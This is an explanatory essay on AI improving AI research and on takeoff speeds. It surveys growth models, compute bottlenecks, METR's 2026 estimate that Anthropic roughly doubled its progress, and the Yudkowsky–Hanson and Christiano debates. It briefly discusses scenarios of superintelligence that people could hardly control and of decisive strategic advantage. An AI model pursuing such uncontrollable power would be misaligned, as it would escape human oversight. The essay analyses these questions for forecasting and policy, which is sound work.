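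Infinite growth is much harder to reach if the AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. Under the continuous rule $dA/dt = A^2$, with time in years, an $A$ that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one year. If the AI instead adds $A^2$ once a year, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. It grows extremely fast, but every number in it is finite. If each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so $A$ cannot become infinite by then, whatever finite amount each round adds.

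Growth can be singular only if the rounds themselves become shorter and shorter. Ord takes his main example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who described it in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the work of designing computers. After the first doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

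$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years, as before. After that, speed doubles every month, or increases 4,096-fold a year. So a minimum time per round rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be fast enough to overwhelm everyone.

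Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold. The generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes, must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to more than any finite amount. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, although the first million add up to only about 14 years. Ord compares a system that multiplies its ability by $2^A$ in each round, with generation times of $1/n$, and one that adds only $1/n$ in its $n$th round, with generation times of $1/n^{1.01}$. Only the second system is singular, even though it improves less in each round, because the first system's generation times have no finite total.

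The comparison also shows that whether a system is singular may matter little in practice. If both systems start at 1 and their first rounds take a year, the one that isn't singular reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. The singular one reaches about 70 after 50 years and becomes infinite about 50 years after that. Ord acknowledges that his categories describe what happens at infinity, and that a real process would depart from the model long before then.

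His more practical conclusion is that accelerating growth doesn't mean infinite growth is coming. If an AI's capability $A$ rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. That is about 1,300-fold in the first year, but $A$ would always be finite, even though many readers of the economic models would infer an approaching singularity.

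The course Ord finds plausible has four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. AI then shortens the time between generations, and the growth rate climbs. Once the generations can get no shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally it levels off, perhaps because the hardware, the algorithms or the training data have reached their limits, which could happen far below the limits of intelligence itself. But even a company that did ten years of human-speed research every year would create many of the dangers, though growth would still be exponential.

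### What the growth is growth of

Whether progress accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it. A chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.33 each year. Ord argues that neither description is clearly the right one.

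Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice. If $A$ becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm. But one measure can become infinite while another stays finite. If a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

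Ord applies the same reasoning to effective compute. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but with current methods, ability could still level off in fields where no algorithm can rate the quality of an answer. An explosion in efficiency might therefore leave machines no better than people at some things.

This is a serious objection to treating an efficiency explosion as a route to superintelligence, but it depends on the AI researchers keeping today's methods. They might use their extra labour to find ways of learning that need fewer checkable answers.

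### Is compute for experiments the bottleneck?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a laboratory's chips are already in use, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting. Jones's equation leaves this out because research labour is its only input.

How much it matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists often model this with a formula for the rate of discovery $R$:

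$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

$L$ is research labour, $E$ is the compute for experiments, and both start at 1. $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other, and a lower $\rho$ makes replacement harder. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{LE}$, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. The table keeps $E$ at 1 and shows the rate of discovery as $L$ increases.

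| How well labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly well ($\rho$ near 0) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Less well ($\rho = -0.4$) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Modest differences in $\rho$ therefore determine whether unlimited AI labour would transform the pace of research or multiply it by less than six. The historical evidence doesn't settle which value is right. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the relationship from data on four AI companies, using two versions of a model. Labour could readily replace compute in one version but hardly at all in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

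Davidson has argued against the pessimistic estimates. They come from ordinary ranges of labour and compute, and nobody has observed what happens when labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same. Abundant researchers could design experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models, fix mistakes before they waste a run and stop unpromising runs early. These are good reasons to expect faster progress than a strict compute bottleneck would allow, but they don't show that the gains would continue indefinitely. Some results from small models don't hold for large ones, and the only way to find out which is to train a large one.

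A similar dispute concerns coding. METR's *Notes* report that contributors at Anthropic merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reasoned that if half of a researcher's time went on other work, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The eightfold increase suggests that the other work is not such a strict limit, and Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The extra code may be worth less, since people try more doubtful ideas when trying them takes less effort.

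### Research taste

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can get more from it by choosing better experiments. AI researchers call this skill research taste. It includes sensing which ideas will work, which small test will reveal the most, and when to give up.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, five of which lead to lasting improvements. Faster programmers won't help if the chips are already in constant use. A researcher with better judgement might choose 100 experiments of which 15 succeed, tripling progress on the same hardware. Extra copies of a mediocre researcher might not have the same effect, because they might all favour the same poor ideas.

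The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, includes taste as a separate quantity in its model. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how valuable the average experiment is. The forecasters estimate how much an AI's taste would improve, within the range of human researchers and beyond it, as effective compute grows. Davidson's reply to the argument that compute is a bottleneck also relies on taste, since he expects AI with better judgement to learn more from each experiment.

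Taste can create a feedback loop of its own. Suppose the number of experiments stays fixed and the value of each one rises as $A^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ measures how much taste improves with general ability. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1+\theta-\beta},$$

and progress speeds up if $\theta$ is greater than $\beta$, even with no extra chips or workers. This comes closer to Good's idea than the labour model does, because the researchers really do get better.

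The approach is weak because almost nobody has measured taste. Forecasters base their estimates largely on researchers' opinions of how much their best colleagues outperform ordinary ones, and extending that scale beyond the best human is a guess. Taste is also hard to train, because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. The little evidence available suggests that AI's taste lags behind its technical skill. For example, the models did poorly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI.

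### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and did enough work to occupy two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

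METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
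| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

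METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could help its competitors. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

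The result surprised some experienced forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that the scores of public models alone would suggest a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise growth at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot test those models.

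Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

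Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters even though it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

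### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have increased the supply of research labour by much more. Cotra (2026) gives a three-step argument for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. If AI speeds up only the algorithms and not the supply of chips, the algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
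2. Discovering better algorithms requires both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments hasn't changed, then $R = \sqrt{LE}$, and labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is necessary to keep up the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the figure may be about 10.

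Epoch AI's growth figures lead to a similar answer. Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, combining a 3.6-fold gain from chips and spending with a gain of about 3-fold from algorithms. To double the overall growth rate without faster growth in chips or spending, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast, and the square of 3.2 is about 10.

Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve this.

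Her estimate depends heavily on the second step. If labour contributed only 30% to discovery and experiments 70%, a 2.5-fold speed-up would require about 21 times the labour. With the shares reversed, it would require less than four times as much. The estimate also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index always represents the same growth in effective compute. Cotra notes that her figure matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own gain at about 12-fold, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects accurately.

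METR's finding counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, because AI labour could not have caused most of a doubling if experiments limited progress completely. But a roughly threefold speed-up in algorithms is below the ceiling of 5.7 that the table gives for a $\rho$ of −0.4, so a weaker bottleneck could still stop the acceleration before long.

### Patel's case

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. Until recently, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and equal or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

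Apart from METR's report, his evidence comes from the companies. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. These figures show how much the companies rely on AI but don't measure how much more they discover.

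His main argument is about the kind of work that AI research requires. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models made this progress mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Ord has objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company is satisfied if a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, even if nobody knows why it works.

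His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredients were already known. A system that kept trying combinations of existing ideas might find many more inventions of this kind.

The comparison with mathematics is persuasive about the kind of skill involved, but less so about speed. A computer can check a proof for very little money, so a model can try thousands of approaches, but testing a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. AI research has good tests, but the most informative ones are expensive. The dispute over experimental compute is about this limit.

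### Objections and answers

Patel answered his critics later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One of them uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is worse than people at almost everything and still can't replace his video editor, but he argues that it needn't be good at every job to speed up AI research. If it compressed the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, the resulting systems would be better at nearly everything, including work that the AI researchers themselves could not do.

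Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A company must turn a vague idea such as good judgement into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen. Others could include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that improvements made for one task spread to others. The transformer was designed for translation, but also worked for predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding, and became useful in many other fields.

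This is a reasonable answer for general learning methods. It is weaker for abilities that no test on his list measures, because a small fall in average loss can hide a large gain in one ability or no gain in another.

Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary training data. Patel cites a study he commissioned from Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Han compared public collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text, which machine-learning researchers produce without being experts in other subjects. An AI that can do machine-learning research could presumably do the same. But this evidence concerns learning from text, and is less relevant to teaching a model a profession in which experts disagree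 about what good work is.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback

AI can speed up research without starting a loop that sustains itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress that is very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace.

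His estimate puts the present loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where a loop with a strength of 1 barely sustains itself. The further improvements resulting from one improvement would then add only 11% to 25% to the original gain.

Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, which appeared less than six weeks later, weakens that argument, though a doubling is not runaway acceleration. The report is also hard to reconcile with feedback as weak as he estimates, but it doesn't refute him, because a company that brings in a lot of AI labour for the first time will speed up even if each later improvement adds little. This would be the one-time gain Hanson described, and after a single year it would look much like the start of an explosion.

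The two should become easier to tell apart as AI takes over more of the research. If growth in computing power stays the same and the pace of progress keeps rising, the feedback is probably strong. If the pace settles at twice the old rate or falls back, ideas are getting harder to find at least as fast as AI is getting better at finding them. But Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove what will happen later, because the feedback may strengthen or weaken as capability rises. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training on checkable tasks. Naam also asks for better data. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

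## What this implies for a fast or a slow takeoff

If AI speeds up AI research enough, machines could go from human level to superintelligence quickly, but factories, hospitals and national economies might not change as quickly. People who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow are often talking about different changes, some about AI capability and others about its effects on the wider world.

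### Three ways to time a takeoff

In his 2014 book, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if that takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A takeoff's measured length depends on the starting point. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that people with the shortest AGI forecasts often mean a mild version of AGI, which makes the takeoff they predict look longer.

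In his 2018 essay, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and as fast if it doesn't. Output now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling would be followed by one in two years and another in one year, and output would rise eightfold in seven years. Christiano expected AI to have large effects on the economy earlier than believers in a fast takeoff did, because he thought weaker systems would already be very valuable.

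Cotra compares takeoff speeds by looking at progress in physical technology. She takes the average pace of the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and supposes that from 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. She then asks how many years of progress at the old pace would happen in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving its own software while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop has to include robots, chip factories and everything else that AI depends on. Progress then speeds up more gradually, and people can see it happening earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it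 from slowing down.

Her measure avoids having to decide how capable a machine must be to count as superintelligent. But it compares real progress with what people would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe, and it averages across fields that may speed up by very different amounts.

The same events can be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition and a slow one by Christiano's. Suppose that in January 2030 an AI as good as the best human researchers turns itself into a superintelligence in five days. It designs excellent factories, but people still have to find sites, pour concrete and train staff. World output grows by 15% that year, then by 18%, 20% and 25%, so it has doubled by the end of 2033. Output first doubles within a single year in 2037.

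The reverse is also possible. AI might take 30 years to get from human level to superintelligence while strict laws keep it out of most industries. If governments then repealed those laws all at once, output might double in a year without first having doubled over a four-year period.

Cotra thinks this one variable explains much of the disagreement about policy. If a country six months ahead in AI would also be centuries ahead in weapons, it could probably impose its will on everyone else. If AI merely sustains 2% growth for a while longer, the same lead is an ordinary commercial advantage.

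### Speed and kind are separate questions

Whether superintelligence would differ in kind from human intelligence and whether it would arrive quickly are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A mind with concepts that people could never form might take 50 years to build. And once a company had an AI that could do the work of an ordinary engineer, it could run millions of copies as soon as it had the chips, and transform an industry without any ideas beyond human reach. People have held all four combinations of answers to these questions.

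| | Fast | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Differs in kind** | Yudkowsky, in 2008 and 2021 | Kurzweil; More in 1998; Christiano in 2021 |
| **Mainly more or faster minds** | Hanson in 2008 | Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 |

Kurzweil expects machines to match people in 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045, with people merging with their machines in between. He measures this change by computing power, but he also argues that a larger cortex gave our ancestors new kinds of abilities, and that artificial additions to the brain will do so again.

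People usually remember Hanson as the opponent of a fast takeoff, so his place in the table may be surprising. He specifically opposed the idea that one machine would suddenly overtake everyone else. In 2008 he also pointed out that farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow between 60 and 250 times faster. Output was doubling about every 15 years, so a third such jump would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He thought cheap copies of human-like minds could cause such a jump.

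Max More, a philosopher who contributed to Hanson's 1998 collection, accepted that machines could eventually become far more intelligent than people, and that speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't enable it to play chess. But he expected the improvement in machines to take years, decades or even centuries, and called this a surge rather than a singularity.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated takeoff on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project might find a good enough design for a self-improving mind and surpass the rest of the world before anyone could copy it. In a book chapter published that year, he had considered a scenario in which self-improvement produces superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less", a phrase quoted in Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over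 Limiting Intelligence* (2026).

Hanson replied that innovators depend on one another. A team buys most of its tools and parts from others, its discoveries spread to other teams, and it usually gains more by trading than by doing everything itself. No farm or factory had ever outgrown the rest of the world. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse and linked on-screen documents in 1968. Engelbart had set out to use his team's tools to build better tools, yet his laboratory did not take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky answered that this feedback loop was too weak, because a better mouse does not improve its user's brain.

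They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into its design would matter most. He argued that a modest change in design could have enormous effects, and gave the step from ape to human as an example. Hanson thought most ability came from a huge stock of knowledge and many small tricks, which no single team could assemble quickly.

The record since then is mixed. The same basic network design now works for language, images and mathematical proofs, which fits Yudkowsky's view of design better than Hanson's. But training the models required a large part of everything people have written, their developers spend billions of dollars, and several companies have kept pace with one another. That looks much more like Hanson's picture than like a small team with a secret. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that the real test begins only when AI does most of the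 research.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

By 2021 the main argument was between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who held a series of online conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. Both expected superintelligence to far surpass people, so they argued mainly about what would come before it rather than about its quality.

Christiano expected worse versions of any technology to come before better ones. Before any company had an AI that was superb at AI research, it would have one that was fairly good at it, and investors would already be spending heavily because such a system would be profitable. The final step would therefore be small. Yudkowsky replied that some inventions are nearly useless until all the parts work together, just as an aeroplane with nine-tenths of the lift it needs can't take off.

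Yudkowsky also doubted that world output would give any warning. He argued that permits, licences and slow-moving industries would keep early AI out of much of the economy, so output might hardly change before superintelligence arrived. This argument is strong, and it implies that obstacles often cited as reasons to expect slow change make a fast takeoff, by Christiano's definition, more likely. They hold back useful but limited AI, which makes a four-year doubling of output less likely to come first.

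Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding predictions on which they differed, but they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 two companies' models reached that standard. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence, since both had thought it unlikely.

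### What intelligence cannot hurry

More accepted that machines would think fast but doubted that the world would keep up. A very fast mind of human ability would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything on a large scale, it would also need money and help from people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would improve it quickly but without a sudden break. Software is so easy to copy that a large number of these minds is now more likely than a few, but they would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

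Much of a medical research project can consist of waiting. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An infinitely fast designer would have saved only two days, because nearly all the remaining time went on making doses, recruiting volunteers and waiting to see which of them fell ill.

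But eleven months was also far less than the ten years or so that vaccines had usually taken. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing normally run one after another. Much of the usual delay had come from financial caution and queues, which people could remove once they cared enough. The minimum time needed is therefore shorter than past projects suggest.

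Some experiments also have to wait for equipment to be built. Luuk notes that physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. They first needed a powerful enough accelerator, and the one they used occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel. Bostrom similarly wrote in 1998 that without machines that can build things atom by atom, a superintelligence would not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, though important features of the world could still change very quickly. He also thought a superintelligence should be able to develop such machines quickly, which More and Luuk doubt.

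*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of these from their adoption. They compare AI with electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, where much of the error comes from chance.

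The comparison with electricity fits existing companies. A new company run by AI would have no old factory to rearrange and no staff to retrain, and it could take customers from rivals that were slow to change. But it would still need land, permits, suppliers and buyers.

Chaotic systems cause a different kind of delay. Even where a superintelligence could control one without predicting it, as a pinball player controls the ball, it would have to act at the system's pace. To learn what a new crop does to an ecosystem over ten years, it might have to plant the crop and wait.

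### A simulated limit

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tried to put numbers on the limit set by experiments. In his model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, only some of which lead anywhere. Intelligence is the probability $\beta$ that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share $r$ of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is $\beta + (1-\beta)r$, which equals $r + \beta(1-r)$. The "intelligence multiplier" is this chance for a more intelligent agent, with $\beta = b$, divided by the chance for a less intelligent one, with $\beta = a$:

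$$M = \frac{r + b(1-r)}{r + a(1-r)}.$$

Luuk gives the ordinary agent a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the superintelligent agent a $\beta$ of 0.9. If half the hypotheses are useful, the multiplier is only 1.7, because even a random guess often succeeds. It rises to 4.8 if one in ten is useful and to 8.3 if one in a hundred is. It never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9, however rare useful hypotheses become. In the simulations, it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

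Intelligence does not shorten the tests themselves. An agent that always chose perfectly still needed about 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each took one, which is about nine tests' worth of time in both cases. Luuk describes this as a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because superior intelligence brings little advantage when useful hypotheses are common, and when they are rare it brings a large advantage but may still have to wait for slow tests. Compulsory approvals narrow the advantage further. In a digital setting with quick tests, they cut the multiplier from 8.6 to 2.8, because the superintelligent agent wasted so little time that approvals made up most of its total.

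The point about waiting is sound, but the limit of 9 depends on the numbers Luuk chose. When he gave the weaker agent a $\beta$ of 0.0009, the limit rose to 1,000. More importantly, the agent can only choose from a list of hypotheses. It can't think of a better one, settle ten questions with one well-designed experiment, or work out an answer from existing data. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The model therefore mostly describes a mind that is much better at choosing hypotheses, rather than one that differs in kind.

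He also accepts that his argument is much weaker for purely digital work, where a machine can run many tests quickly and at the same time. That exception covers a good deal of AI research, so a takeoff could be fast inside data centres and slow everywhere else.

### Would better minds need fewer experiments?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that means five years, progress would be 20 times as fast as before. Faster thinking alone cannot produce that speedup in a field where people spend much of their time waiting.

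The table assumes that a mind thinks instantly and that the rest of a project consists of experiments that must be run one after another. By Amdahl's law, such a mind would finish in a tenth of the time if thinking originally took up 90% of the project, but in only half the time if thinking took up 50%. To finish sooner, it would also have to reduce the time the experiments take.

| Share of the original time spent thinking | Same number of experiments | Half as many | A tenth as many |
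|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times faster | 20 times | 100 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 11 times |

A century of progress in five years is therefore possible in the middle row if better researchers need only one experiment for every ten that people need now. Cotra's fast view, two centuries of progress in six months, requires a 400-fold speed-up. In a field where people now spend half their time thinking, researchers would have to need only one experiment for every 200.

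Davidson's argument that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment applies to other sciences too. Most experiments fail or show little, and a better theory would often have predicted this. Machines can also simulate some experiments and run many of the others in parallel.

Protein research provides the best example so far of intelligence replacing experiments. Working out a protein's three-dimensional shape in the laboratory often took months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict most shapes well in minutes, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. For many purposes, these predictions replaced laboratory measurements. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it has not shortened the clinical trials that a new drug must pass. Intelligence can replace experiments where earlier ones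 have left a rich enough record. Nobody knows how many fields have such a record that has not yet been put to proper use.

### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress changed several prominent forecasts within days. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its forecasters' dates had hardly moved. On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

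| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
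| AI experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Simple extrapolations by the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027. But in August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. Since the model did not anticipate this, it may be wrong in other ways too, and the forecasters say they have not worked out why it failed. They also call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. If the true speed-up is near the low end of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

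The scenario *AI 2027* is one of the most concrete descriptions of a fast takeoff. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of its writers found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In November they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings could both be right, because the February figure covers many measures of progress and the November one covers only the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

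In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting. He warns that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change such dates substantially.

Christiano's forecast is more striking because he had been the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. On November 16 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development, meaning systems that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

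Under the definition Christiano proposed in 2018, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first single year in which it doubles. Whether a takeoff is fast or slow therefore depends heavily on how output grows after superintelligence arrives. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled during 2029, the takeoff would be fast. If construction, regulation and slow experiments meant that output first doubled over the four years from 2028 to 2031, and only later in a single year, the takeoff would be slow.

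The experts and superforecasters in the table belong to a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. Together, these answers suggest roughly a 40% chance by 2050. AGI here means an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least nine-tenths of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel did not forecast how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence, so its late dates are compatible with a takeoff of any speed.

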